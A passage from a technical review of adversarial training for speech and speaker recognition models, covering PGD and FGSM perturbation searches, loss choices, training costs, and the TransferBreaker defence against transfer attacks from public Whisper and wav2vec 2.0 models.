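$$\Pi_{\text{SNR}}(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{r}{\|\delta\|_2}\right), \qquad r = \|x\|_2 \cdot 10^{-s/20}$$

Suppose a step produces δ = (0.012, −0.004, 0.009). A per-sample limit of 0.01 changes only the first value and gives (0.010, −0.004, 0.009). The norm of δ is 0.0155, so an energy limit of r = 0.01 scales down all three values and gives (0.0077, −0.0026, 0.0058). Clipping to the legal range in step 5 can't break either limit, because the original samples are already between −1 and 1 and clipping only moves the perturbed samples closer to them.

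*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. This suits an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but it is slow. The best-known attack of this type takes hundreds of gradient steps per recording, according to Joshi and colleagues. Adversarial training usually sets a limit on the perturbation's size instead, and searches within that limit for the perturbation that maximises the model's loss.

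The random start makes repeated searches begin in different places, which matters because PGD can stop at a local maximum. Some loss functions also require it. For example, the search may maximise the squared distance between the model's internal representations h(x + δ) and h(x). At δ = 0 this distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and a search that starts there never moves.

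### Gradients through the front end

For a model that reads log-mel features, step 2 has to carry the gradient from the features back to the samples. Write E_b for the energy in mel band b of one frame, X_k for the Fourier coefficient at frequency k, M_bk for the filter weights, w_n for the window and N for the frame length. The feature and its derivative with respect to sample n are

$$\ell_b = \ln E_b, \qquad E_b = \sum_k M_{bk}\,|X_k|^2$$

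$$\frac{\partial \ell_b}{\partial x_n} = \frac{2\,w_n}{E_b} \sum_k M_{bk}\,\mathrm{Re}\big(X_k\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}\big)$$

Each factor comes from one stage of the front end. The logarithm contributes the division by E_b, the mel filters spread the gradient over frequencies, and the Fourier transform turns it back into a value for each sample. The model's input leaves out the phase, but the derivative uses the phase of the recording, so the search doesn't need an algorithm such as Griffin-Lim to estimate it. Because frames overlap, each sample belongs to two or three of them, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. Deep-learning software does all this automatically if the front end consists of differentiable operations. Jati et al. and Joshi et al. both built their front ends this way to attack the waveform directly.

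The division by E_b makes the gradient unstable in quiet passages. If a frame becomes 100 times quieter, its log-energies all fall by the same constant, but the derivatives become 100 times larger because a fixed change to a sample is 100 times larger relative to the sound. The logarithm is undefined in complete silence, so programmers add a small constant c to the energy or set a minimum value. For a simplified band whose energy is the square of an amplitude a, the derivative with the constant added is 2a/(a² + c), which is zero in complete silence and peaks at 1/√c when a = √c. With c = 10⁻¹⁰, the derivative climbs from 0 to 100,000 as the amplitude rises from 0 to 0.00001.

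FGSM and PGD with a per-sample limit use only the sign of the gradient, so these extreme gradient values don't make any sample move further. But the signs can become outdated after one step, because the perturbation in a pause is often louder than the background. With an energy limit, where the step follows the gradient itself, quiet frames can take up most of the step. A random start should reduce both problems, since it adds noise to the pauses before the search computes its first gradient.

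A search that uses inaccurate gradients can make a weak model look strong. Joshi and colleagues protected a speaker recogniser with a vocoder that rebuilt the audio before recognition. They tested this system with two iterative attacks, each with a perturbation limit of 0.01. Accuracy stayed at 99.5% when the attack used approximate gradients for the vocoder, but fell to 0.8% with exact gradients. A training search that approximates part of the front end risks the same error, and the model would then train on perturbations that are too easy.

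### Losses for whole transcripts

A speaker recogniser gives one answer per recording, so the search can maximise the ordinary classification loss. A transcript has many parts, so the search has to maximise a single number that covers all of them.

Besides characters, a CTC model can output a "blank" symbol at any time step. A path is a sequence with one symbol per step, and many paths reduce to the same text once repeated characters are merged and blanks removed. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all paths that give the correct transcript. Suppose the correct text is "a" and there are two time steps, each with a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for blank. Three paths give "a": "a" twice, "a" then blank, and blank then "a". Their probabilities add up to 0.84, so the loss is 0.17. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "a" to 0.3 and raises that of blank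 to 0.7 at both steps, the total falls to 0.51 and the loss rises to 0.67.

For Whisper and similar models, the loss adds up the error on each piece (token) of the transcript:

$$L = -\sum_{l} \log p\big(y_l \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{l-1},\, x + \delta\big)$$

When the search computes this loss, it normally gives the decoder the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have got them wrong. In real use, the decoder continues from its own output, so an early mistake can disrupt later tokens, and the loss doesn't measure this extra damage.

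Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, suspected that summing the loss over a long transcript could dilute perturbations that work on one part of it, so they computed the loss over a window of a few tokens. A single step aimed at one short stretch of a synthetic sentence turned "gave christina a present" into "game christian out priasant" but left the other words intact. To spread the damage, they moved the window along the transcript, scaled the gradient from each position to the same size, and added the gradients before taking the sign. On a tongue-twister, this produced a character error rate of 54.3%, compared with 41.3% for the CTC loss. Combining the two perturbations did less damage than either alone, at 34.8%. These figures come from a single sentence, so they don't establish which loss is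 best.

The loss used in training may not even be the most damaging one to maximise. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues attacked WavLM with 300 PGD steps at the same SNR, using two different losses on 918 recordings. One search maximised the CTC loss, while the other ignored the transcript and maximised the change in the network's final layer. At 20 dB, the CTC search raised the average WER by 20 percentage points and the final-layer search by 47. A likely reason is that the CTC loss has no upper limit. A search can keep increasing it by making a few characters ever less probable, even when the model already gets those characters wrong and the rest of the transcript is correct. (The paper's results for wav2vec 2.0 are harder to use. Its average error rates favour the final-layer search, but its success rates favour CTC.)

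Searches can also combine the two. *ACES* (2026), which studies how speech recognisers handle accents, adds a term to the CTC loss that rewards moving the internal representation along directions associated with accent. The perturbation is still an energy-limited change to the waveform.

### Recordings of unequal length

Software usually adds zeros to the shorter recordings in a training batch so that all have the same length. This padding can accidentally change the budget. Nafez and colleagues compute ε from a recording's average power. If a program averaged the power of a 3-second clip over the 30 seconds of input that Whisper expects, the result would be ten times too low and ε about 3.2 times too small. The training perturbation would then be 10 dB quieter than intended.

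Padding causes a different problem under an energy limit. The zeros don't change the recording's norm, but the search can put part of the perturbation into the padding, where there is no audio. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* computes its norms over unpadded samples only. The search should also keep δ at zero in the padding and scale each recording's gradient separately. Scaling the whole batch's gradient at once would give most of the step to recordings with large gradients and hardly change the others.

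### Searching over features instead

To perturb features, the search runs the front end g once and adds δ to its output. With h for the rest of the model and L now comparing its output with y, the two updates under a per-entry limit are

$$\text{waveform:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L\big(h(g(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big)$$

$$\text{features:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L\big(h(g(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big)$$

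In the second update, the gradient stops at the features, so it does not pass through the unstable logarithm. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 no longer applies, and ε is measured in units of the spectrogram. The search also does not rerun the front end, but for a large model this saves only a small part of the computation.

The two searches also produce different perturbations. By the chain rule, the waveform gradient is Jᵀu, where u is the gradient with respect to the features and J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the samples. Those derivatives are largest where the speech is quiet. A band with an energy of 10⁻⁶ has derivatives about 1,000 times larger than a band with an energy of 1. The waveform search therefore makes most of its changes where a small change in the sound has a large effect on the features. The feature search moves loud and quiet bands by the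 same number of log units, whether or not a small change in the sound could produce that shift. A model trained on one kind of perturbation may therefore get few examples of the other, even if both searches use the same loss and work perfectly.

Kürzinger and colleagues searched for perturbations of log-mel features, changing each entry by at most 0.3. Jati and colleagues perturbed the waveform instead because they considered this more realistic than the feature attacks in most earlier work on speaker recognition.

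### Choosing the number and size of steps

PGD needs enough steps of a suitable size to reach any part of S. In a per-sample search, the allowed range is 2ε wide. Jati et al. and Joshi et al. set the step size to ε/5, so ten steps are just enough to cross the range. Ten steps of ε/20 starting from zero could reach at most ε/2, half the budget. Steps that are too large make samples jump back and forth between the limits.

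Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues begin with steps of about 3% of the energy budget and gradually reduce them to 1%. After the last step, they scale the perturbation up to use the whole budget. Nafez and colleagues halve the step size in their test attack whenever the loss has not improved for ten steps.

Nafez and colleagues also use momentum, which keeps a running sum m of past gradients:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \frac{g}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$$

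With μ = 0.9, each new gradient adjusts the direction without replacing it, so the search is less likely to reverse at every step. In a test on six defended models, a 50-step momentum attack caused a higher WER than 1,000 steps of plain PGD on four of them, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. On the other two, plain PGD caused a WER up to 3.6 points higher. Both attacks were prepared on a public model and then used on the defended ones, so the result partly reflects how well the perturbations transferred. It doesn't show that the momentum search found a higher loss on the model it was attacking.

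Restarting from several random points and keeping the worst result makes the search more thorough, but it multiplies the computation. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness* trains with ten steps and tests with 50 steps and two restarts. Accuracy under attack stopped falling beyond that point. This plateau is reassuring, but every run could still be missing a worse perturbation of a different kind.

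Training searches are often weaker than test attacks because they must run so many times. Nafez and colleagues compensate by allowing larger perturbations during training. They train with 10 steps at 22 dB and test with 50 steps at 27 dB, so the training perturbations can have about 1.8 times the amplitude.

### Models that beat only the single step

A single FGSM step is the inner search that needs the least computation, but the outer minimisation can reduce the loss on FGSM perturbations without making the model robust. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained one speaker recogniser on FGSM perturbations and another on ten-step PGD, both with an ε of 0.002. The FGSM-trained model identified 57.04% of recordings correctly under FGSM, but only 14.86% under ten PGD steps and 9.59% under forty. The PGD-trained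 model identified 78.22% and 75.55% correctly under the same two PGD attacks.

Training can produce this result by bending the loss surface near each recording. The gradient at the recording then points towards a harmless perturbation, even though S still contains damaging ones. A search that recomputes the gradient as it moves can find them.

Label leaking is another possible cause. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and the relationship between the two can be so simple that the model learns to infer the label from the perturbation. For example, with ε = 0.1, one model that Joshi and colleagues trained on FGSM correctly identified 46.4% of clean recordings but 96.1% of recordings perturbed by FGSM. To avoid leaking, Kürzinger and colleagues calculate the perturbation from the model's own transcript instead of the correct one. They also choose ε at random during training,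 which makes it harder for the model to adapt to one step size.

Random budgets made single-step training more competitive in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. They drew ε at random between 0 and 0.01 for both FGSM and PGD training, then tested the trained models against a multi-step attack. With the attack limited to ε = 0.001, the FGSM-trained model had 77.0% accuracy and the PGD-trained model 72.7%. At 0.01, the PGD-trained model did better, with 39.4% against 24.5%. On clean recordings, the FGSM-trained model had 89.1% accuracy and the PGD-trained model 75.5%.

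Training with a strong search can also fail if the perturbation budget, ε, is too large for the model to learn from the examples. Joshi and colleagues' PGD training did not converge with ε above 0.01. At 0.01, clean accuracy fell to 70.9%. For speech with an RMS of 0.05, that budget gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 dB when every sample moves by the full ε.

### Hybrid adversarial training

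Pal and colleagues also tried to improve the search by changing what it maximises. Their hybrid adversarial training adds three losses with equal weight. All three use the network's final output scores:

- The cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of the correct speaker.
- The margin loss compares the correct speaker's score with that of the strongest rival and pushes it below the rival's, by up to 50 points.
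- The feature-scattering loss ignores the speakers' names. It compares a batch of clean recordings with the perturbed batch and finds the pairing between them with the lowest total distance. The search then tries to increase that lowest total.

The pairing prevents the search from succeeding by only making recording A resemble B and B resemble A. Each perturbed recording would be matched with the clean one it now resembled, and the total would stay low. The search therefore has to move the batch as a whole away from the clean recordings.

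Despite its name, the method perturbs only the waveform, by at most 0.002 per sample (roughly 30 dB SNR), and backpropagates through a log-mel front end. "Hybrid" refers to the loss. Pal and colleagues used 100 hours of read speech from 251 people, training on 90% of each person's recordings and testing on the rest. Each search for a perturbation took ten steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last two columns show results under 40-step attacks, one maximising cross-entropy and the other the margin loss.

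| Loss maximised in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99.55 | 6.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy | 97.30 | 88.78 | 75.55 | 75.34 |
| Feature scattering | 96.12 | 82.85 | 53.19 | 32.54 |
| All three | 97.68 | 90.06 | 78.84 | 78.52 |

The hybrid search improved accuracy by a little over 3 points against both PGD attacks without reducing clean accuracy. Pal and colleagues did not report how much results vary between training runs, which matters for a gain this modest. Feature scattering was the weakest of the three losses on its own, but pairing it with cross-entropy worked best of the three possible pairs against ten-step PGD. This fits their argument that different losses expose different weaknesses. Replacing one step with ten gave a far larger improvement than the hybrid search did.

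Later researchers also varied the inner loss, but without the pairing between batches. ACES combines transcription errors with movement of the representation, and *Transferable Adversarial Robustness* trains without labels by maximising movement across the network's layers. Maximising movement does not always give the stronger attack. On the second paper's defended wav2vec 2.0 model, it left keyword-spotting accuracy at 76.7%, while an attack on the margin reduced accuracy to 68.4%. That model had been trained specifically to limit movement, which probably explains part of the difference from Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues' result on an undefended model.

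### The cost of the search

Every PGD step requires a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. An ordinary training update needs one such pair. With K steps and R random starts, an adversarial update needs about

$$R \times K + 1$$

pairs, or one more if the model also trains on the clean recording. FGSM therefore roughly doubles the cost of training, and a ten-step search raises it about elevenfold.

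The measured increase can be smaller. Nafez and colleagues trained on about 30 hours of Polish speech with a single graphics card. Ten-step adversarial training made one pass through the data take about seven times as long, rising from 0.42 to 2.91 hours for Whisper-medium and from 0.14 to 1.00 hours for a large wav2vec 2.0 model. One likely reason is that the search computes gradients only for the input, while an ordinary update also computes them for the weights. If that saves a third of the work, ten search steps take as much computation as 6.7 ordinary updates. Memory use rose much less, from 17.2 to 18.9 gigabytes for Whisper-medium.

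Running two separate searches for each recording almost doubles training time again. Nafez and colleagues' full method uses two kinds of waveform perturbation, one of them computed entirely on a fixed public model. Training took 20.8 hours when one kind was chosen at random for each update. Using both for every update took 40.5 hours and lowered WER under attack only from 24.2% to 23.8%. Searching separately for a waveform perturbation and a feature perturbation would lengthen training similarly.

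## Updating the model: the outer minimisation

Once the inner search has found a perturbation for each recording in a batch, the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed recordings. As in ordinary training, this step computes the loss, backpropagates it to the weights and moves each weight slightly against its gradient. The inner search then starts again, because the updated model may have a different worst perturbation for each recording.

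### Why the perturbation can stay fixed

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so an exact derivative might seem to require following that dependence back through every step of PGD. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions defined by a maximum, makes this unnecessary. Write φ(θ) for the worst loss on one recording:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

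Suppose that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, that S is closed and bounded, and that a single perturbation δ* gives the maximum. Then

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

The right-hand side treats δ* as a constant. This works because a tiny change in the weights moves the worst perturbation only slightly, and a slight move within S hardly changes the loss near a maximum.

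A toy problem with one weight, θ, and one sample shows how little the loss changes if the perturbation, δ, stays fixed during a small weight update. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6, the loss is highest at δ = 0.6, where it equals 0.18. If θ rises to 0.61 and δ stays at 0.6, the loss rises to 0.186, while a new search would find δ = 0.61 and a loss of 0.18605. Keeping δ fixed therefore misses less than 1% of the increase, and the missed share shrinks as the step gets smaller. In code, developers exclude δ from the gradient calculation before they update the weights, as Nafez and colleagues do.

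If several perturbations tie for the worst, φ may have no gradient at that point. By the theorem, the rate at which the worst loss changes in any direction is then the highest of the rates for the tied perturbations. A step therefore lowers the worst loss only if it lowers the loss on all of them.

### What a local maximum costs

PGD usually stops at a local maximum, so the theorem's main condition fails. Mądry and colleagues partly addressed this by noting that the perturbation PGD finds is the worst one within some smaller region of S around it, and the theorem holds for that region. The update therefore still makes the model safer against that perturbation, but gives no assurance about the rest of S.

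Suppose the search finds a perturbation with a loss of 2.0 and misses one with a loss of 3.0. An update might lower the first loss to 1.7 and raise the second to 3.2. The logged loss would fall even though the worst loss had risen. The loss a search finds can never exceed the true maximum, so any error in the logged loss makes the model look more robust than it is. The speaker recogniser that Pal and colleagues trained on single-step attacks is an extreme case, since most of its apparent robustness disappeared under PGD.

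Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on small images and reached local maxima with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that missing the global maximum matters little in practice. But every run could have missed the same higher-loss perturbation, which is a limitation of any set of restarts.

### Balancing clean and perturbed speech

Many training procedures add the loss on the clean recording to the loss on the perturbed one:

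$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \gamma\, L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The min-max objective has no separate clean term and covers clean speech only indirectly, since S includes δ = 0 and the clean loss therefore can't exceed the worst-case loss. But a model with a moderate worst-case loss on every recording can still transcribe clean speech less well than it could, and adding a clean term counteracts this.

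The formula is ordinary training when γ = 0, and the perturbed recording gets 80% of the weight when γ = 4. If γ is too small, the model gains little robustness, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy on clean speech. Nafez and colleagues tried three values on Polish speech with their full method, which also includes a penalty on internal representations. The table gives WER in percent.

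| γ | Whisper-medium, clean | Whisper-medium, attacked | wav2vec 2.0, clean | wav2vec 2.0, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 24.2 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 24.9 |

Raising γ from 2 to 4 improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Raising it further to 6 makes both slightly worse, probably because a model that misrecognises more clean speech makes most of the same mistakes under attack, and beyond some point these outweigh any robustness the extra weight adds. The differences under attack are small, so avoiding extreme values of γ matters more than choosing an exact one.

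### The price in clean performance

An experiment in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) shows how serious the drawbacks of adversarial training can be. The researchers used ten PGD steps and a per-sample limit to train a recogniser, built with the Kaldi toolkit, on Mini LibriSpeech, which has only five hours of training speech. They then tested it with ten examples of their own targeted attack, which works the key sounds of a spoken command into another recording.

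| Training | Clean WER (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.69 | 10 of 10 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.002 | 19.82 | 3 of 10 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.004 | 31.54 | 1 of 10 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.006 | 58.17 | 0 of 10 |

Part of the drop in successful attacks may come from the damage to the recogniser. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the intended command. If word errors were independent, a recogniser with a WER of 10.69% would get a genuine four-word command entirely right about 64% of the time, falling to 22% at a WER of 31.54% and 3% at 58.17%. An attacker would also find it hard to make such an inaccurate model output a chosen command. The count of successful attacks doesn't distinguish this effect from real robustness, and ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate.

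Zheng and colleagues report that training fails to converge as ε approaches 0.006, which fits the 58.17% in the table. They had kept ε below 0.01 because Joshi and colleagues' speaker recognisers failed to converge above that value. They suggest that this happens because many samples in a recording are close to zero, and a large ε changes them a lot. Scaling ε with each recording's loudness would help with quiet recordings, but not with the pauses in loud ones.

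Large pretrained models lose much less accuracy on clean speech. When Liao and colleagues tested Whisper-small after each of four kinds of adversarial training, its clean WER on English was between 5.70% and 5.86%, up from 4.75%. On Mandarin, the character error rate on clean speech fell from 6.29% to between 5.22% and 5.87%, probably because they trained the defended models on the main training set but appear to have fine-tuned the undefended model on the much smaller development set.

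Measuring how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training requires a comparison model trained on the same data without the perturbations. The public Whisper-medium has a WER of 15.3% on the Polish test set that Nafez and colleagues use. Ordinary fine-tuning on Polish speech reduces this to 9.6%, and standard adversarial fine-tuning reduces it to 12.9%. Adversarial training therefore raises WER by 3.3 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, whereas a comparison with the public model would show a 2.4-point improvement instead.

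That loss shrinks or reverses when the audio is poor. On clean speech, Whisper-medium has a higher error rate after the full method (12.0%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (9.6%). With background chatter at 15 dB SNR, the rates are almost equal, at 13.2% and 12.9%. After heavy telephone-style compression, the full method gives the lower error rate, at 15.6% against 17.8%. For wav2vec 2.0, the full method does better than ordinary fine-tuning under both kinds of distortion. A service that transcribes phone calls might therefore lose no accuracy, while one that transcribes studio recordings would.

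An older method, published by Qi and colleagues in 2023, avoided the loss altogether, but they did not test it against attackers. They perturbed phoneme representations with a single gradient step and trained only the layers after the phoneme stage. To guide the step, they also made an altered copy of each recording with a different pitch, added noise, a missing frequency band, silent gaps or echoes. The step raised the transcription loss while keeping the model's predictions for the perturbed original and the perturbed copy similar. This was meant to favour perturbations that do not depend on small details of one recording.

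WER on clean LibriSpeech was 3.32%, about the same as the 3.34% from ordinary training. The average WER on eight other speech collections fell from 36.47% to 32.58%. It fell to 34.18% with altered copies but no adversarial step, and to 35.18% with unguided phoneme perturbations. The average was higher with other perturbation budgets, at 34.42% for half the chosen ε and 33.24% for 1.5 times the chosen ε. These results measure robustness to unfamiliar speakers, styles and microphones, not to attacks.

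### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

A network trained from scratch has to learn speech and robustness at the same time. In fine-tuning, the network starts from weights that already transcribe speech well, and adversarial updates adjust them in small steps. Nafez and colleagues make only four passes through about 30 hours of speech in each language.

The published results favour fine-tuning, but they don't show that it caused the smaller rise in error. At ε = 0.002, adversarial training raised the error rate of Zheng and colleagues' small recogniser by 85%. In Nafez and colleagues' tests, standard adversarial fine-tuning raised the average error rate of large models by 24% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, even though the training perturbations were probably louder. But the large models had far more parameters and had been trained on far more speech before adversarial training began.

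Fine-tuning also takes much less computation. Zheng and colleagues needed about ten days on six graphics cards to train on five hours of speech. Standard adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper-medium on 30 hours of Polish takes about 12 hours on one newer card. Differences in software and hardware account for some of that gap, and the fine-tuned model also benefits from the enormous amount of computation OpenAI had already used for pretraining.

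Large models are at risk of adversarial overfitting, becoming robust on their training examples but not on new ones. *SAFER* (2025) describes large image transformers as particularly prone to this, which lowers both their clean and robust accuracy. To reduce overfitting, it fine-tunes only the few layers most susceptible to it and favours weights around which the loss stays low. Whisper's encoder is also a transformer, so the risk may carry over to speech, but the evidence comes from images.

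Wang, Wu and Liu proposed another selective approach at the 2026 ICASSP speech and signal-processing conference. They compare Whisper's internal representations of clean and attacked speech to find the layers that attacks disturb most. During adversarial fine-tuning, they add penalties that keep the attention patterns and features similar for the two versions. Attention determines how much each moment of audio contributes to the representation of every other moment. They aim to avoid the large accuracy losses that researchers tolerated in smaller models. They tested the method on Whisper with English speech from LibriSpeech, so it is unknown whether it works for other models and languages.

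Fine-tuning a public model has a security drawback, because an attacker can download the same model. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two public models on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, then attacked them with perturbations prepared on the originals. Going from 30 hours to 1,000 made the models better at Polish but left most of the inherited weaknesses in place, as the WER under attack fell by only four or five points and remained around 82%.

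### Training against the public model

Nafez and colleagues designed TransferBreaker for cases where an organisation fine-tunes a public speech recogniser and keeps the result private. The attacker knows the public model's weights but can't query the private model. The researchers tested the method in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, on two Whisper models, a large wav2vec 2.0 model and MMS-1B, a multilingual recogniser with about a billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average WER was 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% under attacks prepared on the public model at 27 dB.

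Standard adversarial fine-tuning searches for perturbations that fool the current version of the private model. It reduced the WER under attack to 42.8%, at a clean WER of 20.3%. TransferBreaker's central change is to run the search on the fixed public model instead. With θ_b for the public model's weights and θ for the private model's, training becomes

$$\delta_{\text{base}} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta_b, x + \delta, y), \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{base}}, y)\big]$$

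Because δ_base does not change as the private model learns, this is no longer a min-max problem and Danskin's theorem isn't needed. The search for δ_base also starts from zero rather than a random point, so a developer could in principle compute one perturbation per recording and reuse it in every pass.

A first-order approximation shows how the two kinds of training differ. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the gradient times the perturbation. Write L_t for the private (target) model's loss and L_b for the public (base) model's. Under a per-sample limit ε, the extra loss that training tries to reduce is

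$$\text{standard:}\quad \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|_1$$

$$\text{public model:}\quad \varepsilon\,\big\langle \nabla_x L_t,\ \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_b)\big\rangle$$

The standard expression adds up the private model's sensitivity to every sample, while the public-model expression counts that sensitivity only along the direction that most hurts the public model's performance.

If a recording has three samples, ε = 0.01, and the public model's gradient has the signs (+, −, +), then δ_base is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). If the private model's gradient is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), this perturbation changes its loss by 0.004 − 0.005 + 0.001 = 0, so training against the public model has no increase in loss left to correct. An attacker who knew the private model would choose (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and raise its loss by 0.010, which standard adversarial training would still try to reduce. Training against the public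 model is therefore an easier goal, but it protects against fewer attacks.

Nafez and colleagues argue that the standard goal is too demanding for speech recognition, where Whisper picks from over 50,000 tokens at every step of a long output. Their results fit this argument. Averaged over three models and three languages, training on public-model perturbations alone gave a WER of 27.3% under attack and 18.9% on clean audio, compared with 42.6% and 21.2% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. Doubling the length of standard training on Polish helped by only about two points. The approximation is rough at these budgets because the loss is curved, so it explains which method should do better against this attacker but not by how much.

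### The mixed gradient and the latent regulariser

An attacker who knows about the defence doesn't have to attack the public model. The attacker can put the public model through the same training, with different data, and prepare perturbations on the resulting copy. To resist this, TransferBreaker draws half of its training perturbations from a second search, called HybridGrad, which mixes the gradients of the two models. At step j of n, the search updates its momentum m with

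$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \left(1 - \frac{\rho j}{n}\right)\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|_1} + \frac{\rho j}{n}\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}$$

Here g_b and g_t are the gradients of the public and private models, and ρ is 0.5. In a ten-step search, the private model's gradient has a weight of 5% at the first step and 50% at the last. The perturbation therefore begins as an attack on the public model and shifts towards weaknesses that the private model shares. Nafez and colleagues expect a copy of the private model to have these weaknesses too.

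The best way to mix the gradients is less clear. On Polish with Whisper-medium, the rising schedule gave a WER of 44.1% against an attacker's copy. Reversing the schedule gave 44.8%, and equal weights throughout gave 49.0%. If the order mattered for the reason Nafez and colleagues give, reversing it should have done more harm than equal weighting.

The final component is a latent regulariser, a penalty on the network's internal representations. With h_t and h_b for the encoder outputs of the private and public models and d for the number of values compared, the penalty is

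$$L_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x + \delta) - h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

It keeps the private model's representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of the same speech without the attack. The idea came from a correlation: recordings whose representations moved further under attack also tended to have more transcription errors. The full training loss combines the three terms, with δ chosen by coin flip between the public-model search and the mixed search:

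$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta, x, y) + 4\,L(\theta, x + \delta, y) + 2.5\,L_{\text{latent}}$$

The penalty compares the private model's representation of attacked speech with the public model's representation of clean speech, which stays fixed because the public model is frozen. If the target were the private model's own clean representation, training could adjust both representations, and the network could minimise the penalty by giving all speech the same one.

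Nafez and colleagues split the frozen target's effect on the update into two parts. The first pulls the attacked representation towards the private model's current clean representation. The second pulls it back towards the public model by an amount that depends on how far the clean representation has drifted during fine-tuning. The second part is zero at the start of training because the models are identical.

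To test whether the second part helps, they compared the frozen target with a version that uses the private model's own clean representation but blocks the loophole. For Whisper-medium on Polish, the WER under attack was 28.4% with no penalty, 26.6% with the private model's own representation and 24.2% with the frozen one. The order was the same for Portuguese and for wav2vec 2.0, where the gains were smaller. Clean WER changed by less than one point in either direction, which suggests that resisting drift did little to hinder adaptation to a new language. Other methods anchor several layers in this way.

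The table shows what each component contributes. The figures are WERs in percent, averaged over the published results for Polish and Portuguese on Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B. For the last column, the attacker trained a copy of the model with the full method and prepared the attacks on it.

| Training | Clean | Attack from public model | Attack from trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
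| Public-model perturbations | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| The same, with latent regulariser | 15.2 | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| The same, with mixed gradients but no regulariser | 15.9 | 26.6 | 44.5 |
| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Public-model perturbations and the latent regulariser give the best protection against the attacker they were designed for, but the worst against one who trains a copy. Mixed gradients fix most of that weakness, though protection against the simpler attack drops by a few points. Across all four models and three languages, the full method reduced the average WER under attacks from the public model from 92.6% to 27.8%, with a clean WER of 18.9%. It also worked with only about two and a half hours of Finnish training speech, reducing WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% while clean WER rose from 15.8% to 17.6%.

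### What an adaptive attacker recovers

The protection weakens steadily as the attacker learns more. The next table averages the published WERs of Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on Polish and Portuguese after the full training. The same models have a WER of 17.0% on clean speech.

| What the attacker has | WER under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| The public model | 25.9 |
| The training method and other data | 44.6 |
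| The training method and the private model's data | 49.1 |
| The private model's weights | 57.8 |

An attacker who trains a copy of the private model on other recordings recovers nearly 60% of the difference between the weakest and the strongest attack. Using the private model's own training data raises this to almost three quarters. The other recordings came from audiobooks, while the private model had trained on volunteers reading sentences aloud, so the attacker did not need closely matched speech. One consumer graphics card can train a copy of Whisper-medium in under a day.

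Nafez and colleagues also gave the attacker six versions of the copy, saved at different points in its training, and searched for weaknesses that all six shared. This used about 12 times as much computation but raised the WER by only about two points. The small gain suggests that the single-copy attack was already close to the limit for this approach.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning does about as well as the full method once the attacker has the private model's weights, with an average WER of 57.6%. Against attacks from a trained copy, the full method's advantage is only 1.9 points, compared with 13.6 points against attacks from the public model. The large improvement therefore depends on the attacker not reproducing the defence. TransferBreaker helps a lot against off-the-shelf attacks, but a determined attacker could still cause error rates above 40%, even if the weights stay secret.

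These experiments add all perturbations to the waveform, both in training and in attacks. The latent regulariser limits how far waveform perturbations can move the model's internal representations, but training never perturbs those representations directly.

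## What training on waveforms alone leaves open

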